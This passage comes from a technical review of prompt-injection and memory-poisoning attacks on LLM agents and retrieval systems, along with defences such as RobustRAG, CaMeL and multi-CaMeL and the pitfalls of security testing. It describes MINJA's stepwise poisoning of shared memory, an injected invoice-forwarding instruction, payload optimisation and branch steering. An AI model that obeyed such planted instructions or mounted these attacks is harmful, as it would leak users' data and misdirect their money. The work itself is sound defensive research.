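Other differences could help the attacker. In ordinary work, tool outputs often contain instructions that the user wants the agent to follow, such as setup steps for a software project. An agent that ignores every instruction it reads would do well in an injection test but be of little use for such work. *StepGuard* (2026) tests its safeguards on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that includes helpful third-party instructions, longer tasks, and plans that must change midway.

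The security company PromptArmor built its *FrontierBreach* benchmark around long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. The company claims that this is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. It has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, but if the claim is correct, other benchmarks may show low attack success rates partly because their tasks are simple.

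Another simplification is that AgentDojo inspects the environment when the user's task ends. If an agent saved a payload to its memory and acted on it a week later, the test would record a failed attack.

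## Poisoned entries in an agent's long-term memory

If an agent has no long-term memory, an injected payload can act only until the session ends, because the next task starts with a fresh context. With memory, a single email can affect the agent's work weeks later, even after the user has deleted the email, with no further effort from the attacker.

### Writing, rewriting and retrieving

Suppose an office assistant reads a supplier's email on Monday that contains an injected instruction to copy all invoices to an attacker's address. No invoices go out that day, so the assistant copies nothing. After the session, the memory component condenses what the assistant read into notes, one of which records the instruction as the user's preference. On Thursday the user asks the assistant to invoice a client. The assistant retrieves the note, copies the invoice to the attacker and saves a record of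 having done so. The memory now contains two entries that support the instruction, and the newer one looks like a report of routine work.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe this cycle with two operations. If t counts sessions,

cₜ = R(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ),  Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Here xₜ is the user's request, and R retrieves the text cₜ from the memory as the previous session left it. The record τₜ covers the whole session, including tool outputs and the final answer. U uses this record to update the memory, and may extract facts, merge notes or rewrite old entries. The agent's actions in session t depend on cₜ and become part of τₜ, so one session's output can become a later session's input.

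Yang and colleagues use "persistence" for when a later session retrieves the entry that first stored the payload, and "propagation" for when it retrieves a poisoned entry created or rewritten in a session after the first. In the example, Monday's note persists, and Thursday's record results from propagation. A user who found and deleted the note would still have the poisoned record in the agent's memory.

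Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four ways for text to enter an agent's memory. The agent may obey an explicit instruction to remember something, which is the only one of the four that requires text resembling a command. It may also save whatever seems useful under a standing policy, summarise a long session when its context fills up, or turn a completed task into a reusable procedure.

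In a comparison of two agents running on the same model, payloads that simply stated a false fact entered memory 8% of the time with OpenClaw and 65% with Hermes, which saves information more freely. Hermes also gives the model its saved memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Across all attack types, stored payloads influenced a related task in a later session 17% of the time with OpenClaw and 65% with Hermes.

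### Injecting memories through ordinary queries

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MINJA, an attack for someone who can only send the agent queries and read its answers. It targets agents that store each query with the reasoning it led to, and later retrieve the entries most similar to a new query as worked examples.

In the hospital version, the attacker wants the agent to answer questions about patient A with patient B's data:

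1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a passage claiming that A's data are now stored under B. The agent's reasoning moves from A to B, and the memory saves the question and the reasoning.
2. The attacker repeats the question with less and less of the added passage. The records saved so far now serve as examples, so the agent keeps making the same mistake with less prompting.
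3. Eventually the saved question looks ordinary, but the saved reasoning still leads to B. When a doctor asks about A, the retriever finds this record because the questions are similar.

In MINJA, the retriever matches a clean question, and the harmful part is in reasoning that the agent wrote itself. This avoids the usual conflict between a strong payload and a close match to the query.

Dong and colleagues tested a medical-records agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent. For each victim, they mixed 10 or 15 attack queries with 30 or 50 harmless ones from other users. The agent produced the reasoning the attacker wanted for 98.2% of attack queries on average, and for more than 95% in every combination of model and dataset. Attack success, the share of later victim queries that led to the same kind of reasoning, averaged 76.8%. It ranged from 57.0% on MIMIC-III, a database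 of hospital records, to 98.9% in the shopping tests with GPT-4o. An earlier version of the paper reported attack success above 70% on most datasets. In the final version, two of the four datasets exceed 70%, and a third dataset reaches 68.9%.

MINJA needs a memory that all users share. If an assistant keeps a separate memory for each user, the attacker first has to get into the victim's account.

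### Competition from legitimate memories

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues argued in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026) that these tests had used idealised conditions, with little in memory beforehand and a fixed number of retrieved records. They attacked a medical-records agent using 50 wordings of MINJA's added passage and changed the conditions one at a time. The table shows attack success.

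| Legitimate memories at the start | Attack queries | Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six | 2 | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six | 4 | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| Six | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six legitimate memories were enough to stop most attacks, although only two of them concerned the victim. The retriever ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. By that measure, ordinary questions about the same patient were closer to the doctor's question than the attacker's longer ones were. Doubling the number of attack queries didn't help the attacker, but retrieving more records did. With four attack records and six legitimate ones, retrieving ten returns nearly the whole memory, so the legitimate records can hardly keep the attack records out.

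The drop from 62% to 7% is good evidence that relevant memories can displace malicious ones. But 7% is a poor estimate of what MINJA could achieve at full strength. Sunil and colleagues used two to four attack queries, whereas the original experiments used 15 on medical records and shortened each one several times. They also tested only one pair of patients and replaced the embedding-based retriever with edit distance.

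They conclude that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be very hard to attack. The original results suggest that this depends on the data. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, attack success on MIMIC-III fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. On eICU, another medical database, it fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and in the shopping tests it stayed near 98%. Dong and colleagues suggest that questions in MIMIC-III are short and similar from one patient to the next, which makes the malicious records harder to retrieve. As with poisoned documents, the number of harmless records that closely match the victim's query seems to matter more than the size of the collection. None of the harmless queries in the original tests mentioned the victim, so the tests left out the records that would compete most strongly with the malicious ones.

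### A weaker attack today and a stronger one tomorrow

Yang and colleagues compared five memory systems. A-MEM keeps linked notes, Graphiti stores facts as a graph, Mem0 extracts separate facts, and Memora links extracted facts to the sessions they came from. Letta combines searchable archives with a small core memory that the agent reads in every session.

The benchmark joins tasks from AgentDojo's four simulated domains into 155 sequences of 3 to 60 sessions. Of these, 93 stay within one domain, 31 mix all four, and 31 repeat the mixed sequences with a long chat history added at the start. The payload appears once, in a tool output, usually in the first session. The benchmark tracks whether the payload enters memory, how many later sessions retrieve it, and how many later tasks it affects. These measures track each stage of the attack separately, as the retrieval, reranking and generation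 rates did for product search.

The researchers also built an optimiser that uses a language model to refine payloads in the same kind of loop as the search attack on tool-using agents. The model is given a description of the memory system and feedback on whether each payload was lost during storage, was not retrieved later, or reached the agent without effect. The optimiser tests candidates in a separate environment with different tasks and tools. It selects the payload that affects the most later tasks, provided that the agent still completes nearly as many legitimate ones.

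The table shows results for sequences within one domain, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. Each cell gives the rate before and after optimisation.

| Memory system | Attack succeeds in the session of injection | Runs affected later | Later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 25.27% → 19.35% | 45.70% → 70.97% | 21.02% → 44.01% |
| Graphiti | 23.12% → 4.30% | 24.73% → 30.11% | 7.76% → 9.31% |
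| Letta | 24.19% → 25.81% | 16.67% → 50.54% | 15.30% → 46.26% |
| Mem0 | 20.97% → 9.68% | 14.52% → 39.78% | 7.90% → 21.02% |
| Memora | 23.12% → 24.73% | 38.71% → 66.67% | 20.38% → 29.76% |

With A-MEM, a tester who stopped after the first session would have rated the optimised payload as the weaker one, although it affected far more runs in later sessions. Its immediate success was lower by only about six runs in 93, which could be chance. The reversal is clearer with Mem0, where immediate success halved while the share of runs affected later nearly tripled. The optimiser scored payloads only on later sessions, so it did not select for immediate success.

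The gains came from different stages. With Mem0, the payload entered memory 77% of the time, up from 61%. A-MEM had already stored and retrieved the original payload almost every time, so the gain there came from the agent becoming twice as likely to act on a retrieved payload. Graphiti stored nearly every payload but retrieved one in only about a third of later sessions, because its search returns short facts from the graph and often leaves out the stored text.

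Optimisation also increased propagation. With A-MEM, the share of poisoned retrievals that included an entry from a later session rose from 40% to 63%, so deleting the original entry would often leave a copy behind. But the optimised payloads also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents using Letta completed, from 69% to 54%, and a user might notice the drop.

### Letta's zero

In those tests the memory started empty, as it does for a new user. To simulate an established user, Yang and colleagues first replayed about 50 harmless chat sessions, some 500 messages on average, and then ran the mixed sequences with the payload in the first task.

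| Memory system | Later sessions that retrieve the payload, without and with history | Runs affected later, without and with history |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70% → 38% | 46.77% → 31.45% |
| Graphiti | 13% → 5% | 25.00% → 12.90% |
| Letta | 56% → 8% | 37.90% → 0% |
| Mem0 | 38% → 19% | 32.26% → 21.77% |
| Memora | 74% → 44% | 60.48% → 45.16% |

The payload affected only about 5% of later tasks with Memora, but a run had 21 later tasks on average, so nearly half of the runs had at least one affected task. With Letta, none of the 124 runs had an affected task.

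The zero success rate against Letta shows that payloads built for an empty memory fail in one that already contains entries. It is weak evidence of robustness, because the optimiser started every trial with an empty memory, and Yang and colleagues don't report tuning any payload for one with existing entries.

Even with the chat history, the payload entered Letta's memory 96% of the time. Yang and colleagues think the attacks may have failed because the existing memories influenced what Letta promoted to its core memory and how it summarised new information. Without the chat history, Letta was the only system in which the effect didn't fade with time. The attack still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions after the injection, probably because the core memory is always in the context. An adaptive attacker might therefore look for a payload that can reach a full core memory, which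 might give them unusually lasting influence. Running the optimiser again with chat histories already in memory, and using different histories in the final evaluation, would test this.

Another experiment shows that existing memories don't always protect Letta. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) filled five memory systems, including Letta, with a simulated working week of emails, meetings and calendar events before attacking them. Letta stored the payload every time. When the agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini or DeepSeek V4 Flash, every system retrieved the payload at least 79% of the time. Averaged across all five systems and four models, about 60% of attacks changed the agent's behaviour, but Letta's own rate may differ.

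The two experiments also used different tasks to test the payload. Torres and colleagues ended each test with a request that matched the payload, such as writing to the coworker whose address the attacker had changed, while Yang and colleagues counted every later task, whether or not it was related to the payload.

In *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), when a separate model chose which memories to retrieve, it picked the poisoned one for 90–98% of related requests and 3–18% of unrelated ones. An attack's average success rate over all tasks may therefore be low even when its success rate is high on the few tasks the attacker cares about.

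### Screening what enters memory

A payload has to get into memory to work from there, so an obvious defence is to check each entry before saving it. Sunil and colleagues gave every candidate entry a trust score from 0 to 1, based on a language model's assessment and on checks for dangerous code and known attack phrases. They planned to lower the scores of entries as they aged and ignore any entry whose score fell below a threshold.

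Sunil and colleagues ran 101 attack queries against the defence with each of two models. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 entries it examined, including harmless ones. This kept out the poisoned entries, but switching off the agent's memory would have done the same. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the defence accepted 82 entries, 54 of them poisoned. It gave every accepted entry a perfect score of 1.0, so all of them would have passed the threshold at retrieval. The researchers conclude that the score measured the model's confidence more than the entry's safety.

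Detectors built for prompt injection also work less well on payloads that look like ordinary facts or records of past work. The best of the four that Dash and colleagues tried caught only 43% of these, compared with 84% of payloads with obvious signs of an attack, such as an explicit instruction to save something. According to *MemPoison* (2026), defences that check entries as they enter memory become much less effective when the attack goes beyond directly corrupting an entry.

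Pulipaka and colleagues tested system-prompt warnings against an attack that hides a false memory about the user in a document. With one warning, which they had refined automatically against earlier attacks, Kimi K2.6 saved 6% of the false memories, down from 95%. When they let the attacker tune the payload with the warning in place, the share rose to 65%. With the same warning, the share stayed at zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

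In several other cases the adaptive payload did worse than the original. Against a simpler warning, for example, GPT-5.4 saved 84% of the original attacker's false memories about actions it should take, but only 56% of the adaptive attacker's. An attacker could have kept the original payload, so the higher rate is the better estimate of the risk. Tuning an attack to a defence also doesn't guarantee that the attack is strong.

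### Companies that ask assistants to remember them

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that businesses were already trying to plant memories in AI assistants for marketing, a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning. Its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts that tried to do this. The prompts came from 31 real companies, including one security vendor, in fields such as health, finance and legal services.

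The links often sit behind a button offering an AI summary of a web page. Clicking it opens the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt that asks for the summary and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts added paragraphs of advertising. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that let website owners easily add such a button.

These are counts of attempts, which show that companies want to influence assistants' memories. Microsoft doesn't say how many attempts succeeded, but it reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours that people had reported earlier.

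The method also bypasses defences that treat outside text as untrusted, because the instruction arrives as the user's own prompt. An assistant can't refuse all requests to remember things, since people have good reasons to make them.

If an attempt to poison memory does succeed, the user may see nothing wrong. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng et al., 2026) planted rules in business documents, such as one that changed who should receive a reimbursement, then removed the document and gave the agent an ordinary task in a new session. It tested OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Once an agent had stored a rule, it followed the rule in 59–76% of later sessions, depending on the agent and model. In 56% of sessions on average, it followed the rule while completing the task and otherwise behaving normally.

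These rates exclude cases where the agent never stored the rule. The test also made storage easy by asking the agent to adopt a working convention from the material it read. In a separate test with Claude Code, Wang and colleagues inserted four unrelated sessions between the planted rule and the task. The share of all cases in which the agent followed the rule fell by only five percentage points.

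## Defences that offer proofs instead of test results

Letta's score of zero, like the score of every other defence described so far, depends on which attacks the testers tried. A developer who wants justified confidence that a system will resist a stated class of attackers can instead limit what an attacker's text can influence and prove that the limit holds. RobustRAG does this for retrieved passages, and CaMeL does it for agents' actions. Each proof holds only against attackers who cannot violate its assumptions.

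### One vote per passage

In ordinary RAG, one malicious passage can change how the model treats all the others, because they share a context. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a defence that asks the model the question separately for each passage and then combines the answers.

For multiple-choice questions, it simply takes a vote. Suppose the retriever returns k passages and the attacker controls k′ of them. The malicious passages push out the k′ lowest-ranked honest ones, so k − k′ honest passages remain. Counting only their votes, the winner is certain to stay the winner if

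votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > k′

because each malicious passage can add at most one vote to the runner-up. Here is an invented example with five passages, one of them malicious, and a question about the capital of Australia.

| Votes from the four honest passages | Lead | The attacker's best result | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra 3, Sydney 1 | 2 | Canberra wins 3–2 | Yes |
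| Canberra 2, Sydney 1, "I don't know" 1 | 1 | A 2–2 tie | No |

However the attacker words the malicious passage, it can affect only its own vote, because the model never processes it together with the honest passages.

Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and has the model write a final answer from the keywords alone. The attacker can only affect whether keywords near the threshold are kept, since more common ones are always kept and rarer ones are always dropped. To certify a question, Xiang and colleagues run the model with every possible combination of these borderline keywords and check that every resulting answer is correct. If there are more than 15 borderline keywords, they count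 the question as uncertified.

The table shows accuracy with Llama 2 7B and ten passages from Google Search. In the last two columns, one of the ten is malicious.

| Questions | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, prompt injection test | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | – | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61% | 64% | 64% | 34% |
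| Natural Questions | 57% | 56% | 55% | 31% |

The same injection cut ordinary RAG's accuracy to 1% on RealtimeQA's short answers and 2% on Natural Questions. For RobustRAG, the last two columns give an upper and a lower limit on accuracy under the worst possible attack. A stronger attack might reduce accuracy on these Natural Questions queries below 55%, but no attacker who controls one passage in ten can reduce it below 31%.

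These percentages come from samples of 100 questions. Calculating a certificate requires the correct answer and passages known to be benign, so a search engine couldn't use this procedure to mark individual live answers as safe.

### Too many malicious passages, or no majority

The certificate assumes a given number of malicious passages. When five of the ten are malicious, certified accuracy falls to zero. PoisonedRAG's attacker planted five documents for a retriever that returned five, which leaves no votes from benign passages.

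Xiang and colleagues consider a small number of malicious pages realistic for web search, because getting many pages into the top results is difficult. The proof doesn't cover this assumption about the search engine. The promoters of the Chinese bicycle brand, who published 1,185 articles, might well get several into the same ten results. An honest website that repeats a false claim also adds a vote for it.

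Nestaas and colleagues, who tested manipulated product pages on live search engines, think such a vote could work for simple facts but doubt it suits choices among competing products. If five retrieved pages each advertise a different camera, the model may recommend a different camera after reading each page, leaving every camera with one vote and no majority to protect. A model that reads one page at a time also can't compare prices. Questions that require facts from several passages raise a similar problem, which Xiang and colleagues leave to future work.

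Later defences try to keep more of the passages' content. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also gets a separate answer from each passage, but uses another model to check every pair of answers for contradictions. It gives the generator the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, choosing higher-ranked passages if two sets are equally large. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, biographies written this way scored 80 out of 100, compared with 61 for RobustRAG.

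The proof for ReliabilityRAG needs more assumptions, namely that at most a fifth of the passages are malicious and that the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes. The chance that a malicious passage gets through then shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows, but the permitted error rate shrinks too. With ten passages, two malicious, the checker's rate of wrongly finding a contradiction between honest answers must be below about 6%. With 100 passages, 20 malicious, it must be below about 0.6%. The checker that Shen and colleagues used was about 91% accurate on a standard test of sentence pairs and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests measure something slightly different, but they give little reason to think the assumption holds for large numbers of passages.

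*PRA-RAG* (2026) bounds how far poisoned passages can shift the meaning of the combined evidence. This bound doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because even a small shift can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The reported attack success rate, as low as 1% with 71% accuracy, is a test result. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) moves the defence to the retriever and gives a sufficient condition for robustness there.

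### A filter without a certificate

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter designed to stop attackers who plant many documents. Documents written to support the same false answer tend to resemble each other, and in 896 of 900 cases the planted documents were closer to each other than to the honest ones. GuardRAG therefore retrieves ten passages, removes near-duplicates, and clusters the rest by similarity. Among clusters of three or more passages, it deletes the most suspicious, judging each by its size, its compactness and how closely it matches the query.

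In a test on Natural Questions with Llama 2 13B, where five of the ten documents were poisoned, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 80% of the time without a defence, 76% with RobustRAG and 2% with GuardRAG. RobustRAG's failure is consistent with its certificate, which does not cover five poisoned documents in ten.

GuardRAG's 2% is the success rate of one attack that wasn't designed to get past it. Jiao and colleagues also built an attacker who knew about the filter, wrote 15 candidate documents and picked the five least likely to form a cluster. This attack succeeded 23% of the time on HotpotQA. An attacker who wrote 150 candidates might do better, and GuardRAG's design guarantees no limit on how much better. RobustRAG's 31% is less impressive, but it applies to any attack that uses only one passage in ten, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

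The filter can also treat correct passages as an attack because they agree with each other. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. Because GuardRAG never deletes a cluster of fewer than three passages, a single poisoned document that resembles no other always passes the filter, and this is the case where RobustRAG's guarantee is strongest.

### Planning before reading

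Voting doesn't help an agent that has to read one particular email. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed CaMeL, in which the agent decides what to do before it reads anything an attacker could have written. CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models.

Suppose a user asks an office assistant to arrange dinner with a supplier on the date in the supplier's latest email, and to send a confirmation. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

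1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program. The program finds the email, extracts the date, adds the dinner to the calendar and sends the confirmation.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When it needs the date, a quarantined model reads the email and returns a value. This model has no access to tools.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes. Anything calculated from a value inherits its labels.
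4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. For example, the policy may forbid sending private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

If the email contains a payload about forwarding invoices, nothing happens, because the program has no step that looks for invoices. Text from outside can't add a tool call to the plan, however persuasive it is. This property is called control-flow integrity.

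But the payload can still make the quarantined model return the wrong date, and the assistant will then book dinner for the wrong evening. CaMeL restricts what the agent does with information but can't ensure that the information is true. If the payload supplies a false address for the confirmation, only the policy can stop the email. A policy strict enough to do so may also block emails to a genuine new address.

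### CaMeL on AgentDojo

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that, in the original AgentDojo results, CaMeL eliminated nearly all successful attacks with comparable task performance. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks and found that performance depended heavily on the policies.

| Model and set-up | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
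|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, policies off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

The attack counts cover only runs that finished, and 16 tasks are too few for precise estimates. Still, turning on the policies cut the share of completed tasks by almost half with both models, and the plan alone had already stopped nearly every attack.

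Garby and colleagues also point out that many of these attacks were easy to stop. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that a plan for the user's task would never contain, so only the other 47 really test the policies.

With the policies off, one attack succeeded on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents could trigger any of them. Control-flow integrity held because every branch was in the plan, but it did not protect the user.

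The original evaluation counted two injections as successful. In one, the user asked the agent to make a payment described in a document that the attacker had changed. Debenedetti and colleagues had placed such cases outside CaMeL's threat model. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo wrongly scored the quotation as a successful attack.

### Gaps in the label tracking

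CaMeL has no formal proof that its interpreter tracks labels correctly, and Garby and colleagues found cases where it doesn't. Suppose a program marks a customer as rich, then changes the mark only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never runs, and the interpreter leaves the mark labelled as public even though it reveals that the balance is high. The program can then send the mark to anyone. An attacker can't write the program, so the planning model would have to produce this pattern by itself. CaMeL also retries failed programs outside the interpreter, and each failure can reveal a little more about private data.

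Garby and colleagues built an alternative in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and proved that its labels miss no such flows. Their agent, running GPT-5.2, completed 75% of the banking tasks with enforcement on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both through a changed payment document. The agent completed that many tasks partly because its plans may declare chosen pieces of untrusted data acceptable. Without that option, it completed fewer tasks but also blocked the document attack. The proof therefore fully protects only plans that never use the option.

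### Screens and teams of agents

Planning ahead is harder when an agent operates a computer screen, because it can't know what will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model prepare for many possibilities. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four on AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

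An attacker can't add branches to such a plan but can influence which one the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on the advertisement while following its plan for closing cookie notices. Policies are little help here because they can check actions with a clear meaning, such as "send money to this account", but "click at this position" could mean anything.

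The guarantee itself fails when agents work in teams. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave every agent in a team its own CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then inserted the result, which contained the attacker's text, into its instructions to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated those instructions as its user's request, so its planning model read the attacker's text and added an email to an outside address, even though each agent followed its own plan correctly.

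The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model never reads the data. Giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the success rate on industrial maintenance tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. The loss was smaller for the strongest models.

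On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. But the same attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL either, so a zero success rate is weak evidence on its own, as it was for the fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini. The argument that untrusted text can't reach a planning model is stronger evidence, but it assumes that the interpreter tracks every dependency. Multi-CaMeL uses an extended version of CaMeL's interpreter, which still has the gap that Garby and colleagues found.

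## What a failed attack shows

Few compound systems come with a proof of security, so most developers have to judge security from tests. Suppose a tester tries 300 times to get the shop's assistant to recommend one seller's headphones, editing the product page differently each time, and every attempt fails. This result has at least seven possible explanations, each needing a separate check.

| Explanation | Check |
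|---|---|
| The text never reached the model | Save the exact context of every run and look for the payload in it |
| The search for a better text stalled | Plot the best score against the number of attempts, and see whether the search can find a weakness planted on purpose |
| The attack optimised for the wrong thing | See whether attempts with higher scores come closer to the attacker's real goal |
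| The budget was too small | Multiply it by ten and see whether anything changes |
| The judge missed a success | Have people label a random sample of runs, including recorded failures |
| The model recognised the test | Repeat the same cases without the signs of a test, and compare the model's behaviour |
| The system resisted | Show that the attack works with the defence switched off, then keep attacking the stage that blocked it |

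More than one explanation can apply to the same test. Resistance is the hardest to establish because the tester must first rule out the others.

### Payloads that never arrived

Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a benchmark for prompt injection in agents. The software inserted a payload only if a free-text field matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise it ran the case without the payload and still counted it as an attack. As a result, 39 of the 43 payloads never reached the agent.

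The same benchmark also counted false successes, because it recorded a success whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the user's task required that tool. When Shaw rescored recorded runs by what the agent had done with the tool, the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%. An earlier evaluation had found a 62.8% attack success rate against one open-weight model. In the corrected test, that model read the payload in 41 of 43 cases and never followed it.

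Shaw's replacement software starts a test only if the place chosen for the payload exists and the user's task involves reading it. The tools and data needed for the attacker's goal must also exist, and the agent must be able to complete the user's task in the simulated environment.

Even a correctly placed payload may go unread if the agent finishes early. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) deliberately varied the turn at which the agent could first encounter the payload. The attack's odds of success fell about threefold for each extra turn, up to the third, mainly because more tasks ended before the agent reached the payload.

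A test isn't necessarily informative just because the attack was delivered. In *SearchInject* (2026), all 104 planted pages reached the top five search results, and a defence then removed 83 of them from the context. But *SearchInject* confirmed no successful attacks on either of its two models even without the defence, so it couldn't estimate how many attacks the defence prevented. *GRAD* (2026) reports a direct attack that failed in all 68 confirmation runs, and warns that verified delivery doesn't make an attack effective.

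An attack can also fail because the agent is reluctant to act at all. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack succeeded on Claude Haiku 4.5 with the default prompt, but the records showed that the agent often put off financial actions when details were missing. The researchers therefore told it that it had enough information and shouldn't ask for clarification. A developer who gave a deployed agent the same instruction to make it more useful might remove some of its protection.

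### Successes the judge missed

Automatic checks can fail without anyone noticing. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a check that crashes counts as false, so a software error can look like a failed attack. *GRAD* excluded one of AgentDojo's banking goals because its success check conflicted with the transaction it was supposed to verify. A tester can catch such faults by carrying out the attacker's action manually and seeing whether the check records a success.

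A strict definition of success can also hide an attack that is close to working. If an agent sends money to the wrong account, AgentDojo records a failure, even though the attacker may need only a small correction. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) counted partial compliance separately from full success in 14,560 runs of an agent. Its two judges nearly agreed on full success, at 5.6% and 5.3%, but one found partial compliance in 2.0% of runs and the other in 7.3%. By the first judge's count, the agent explicitly refused in 68.4% of runs. In another 21.6%, the hostile text reached the model without producing even partial success, and testers should look in these runs for something to build on.

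Finding missed successes requires people to label runs recorded as failures. *PISmith* (2026) had two people label 200 runs that included both successes and failures. They agreed with the automatic judge on 196, and in the other four the judge had counted a failed attack as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges did little better than chance on average in jailbreak tests, but people labelled only outputs that an initial judge had already called harmful. The study is therefore good evidence of false successes, but it can't show how many successes that initial judge missed.

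Logs can't settle whether the model recognised the test, because a model may mention a test in its written reasoning but can also recognise one without mentioning it. The tester can replace obviously invented names, empty inboxes and implausible tasks with realistic ones, keep everything else the same, and compare the results. If attacks start to succeed, the earlier failures were partly due to the artificial setting. If attacks still fail, the remaining differences between the test and ordinary use could still be affecting the results.

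### Six signs that the search failed

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes six common failures of gradient attacks on classifiers and gives an automatic warning sign for each. The last column of this table adapts those signs for a tester who has only scores and outcomes.

| What went wrong | Sign in a gradient attack | Equivalent without gradients |
|---|---|---|
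| The gradient is unusable | It is zero, or computing it causes an error | Every edit gets the same score |
| The gradient is unreliable | The loss varies greatly between almost identical inputs | The same text gets very different scores when resubmitted |
| The attack software has a bug | An earlier input succeeded, but the attack returned the last one | An earlier text succeeded, but the tester checked only the final one |
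| The search stopped too early | The best loss was still falling in the last ten steps | The best score was still rising when the budget ran out |
| The attack ignored the defence | The input defeats a substitute model but not the real one | The text works in a frozen context but not in the running system |
| The search got trapped | The attack fails even with no limit on how much it can change | The attack fails even without limits on length, wording or position |

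The signs of software bugs, early stopping and attacks that ignore the defence apply here almost unchanged, because checking for them requires only a record of what happened. The sign of an unusable gradient becomes a test for flat scores, which are common in retrieval because of the top-k cut-off.

The test for a trapped search carries over least well to language models. The test removes the limit on how much the attack can change the input. An attack on an image classifier can then turn a picture of a cat into an ordinary picture of a dog, so if it still fails, the problem must be in the search. A language model might refuse an action however the attacker words the request, so a failed attack may not mean that the search was trapped.

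These signs show which parts of the attack to fix. One group of classifiers seemed to keep 48% accuracy under a ten-step attack, but the warning for early stopping appeared on every image. With 100 steps, accuracy fell to zero. Another defence's accuracy fell from 67% to 9% when Pintor and colleagues averaged over random changes, ran more steps and kept the best image found. Two warnings remained, so a better attack might have lowered accuracy further. The team also found that four widely used attack libraries returned the last image even when an earlier one had succeeded.

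The absence of warnings from the indicators doesn't prove robustness, because they cover only known attack failures, but it can make a result more credible. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Gupta, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used the indicators to check earlier reports that larger networks are harder to attack. The indicators detected no known failure in the attack, and larger networks were still harder to attack.

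### Planting a weakness on purpose

A more demanding check is to give the attack a system that certainly has a weakness. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, did this for image classifiers. For each test image, the procedure is:

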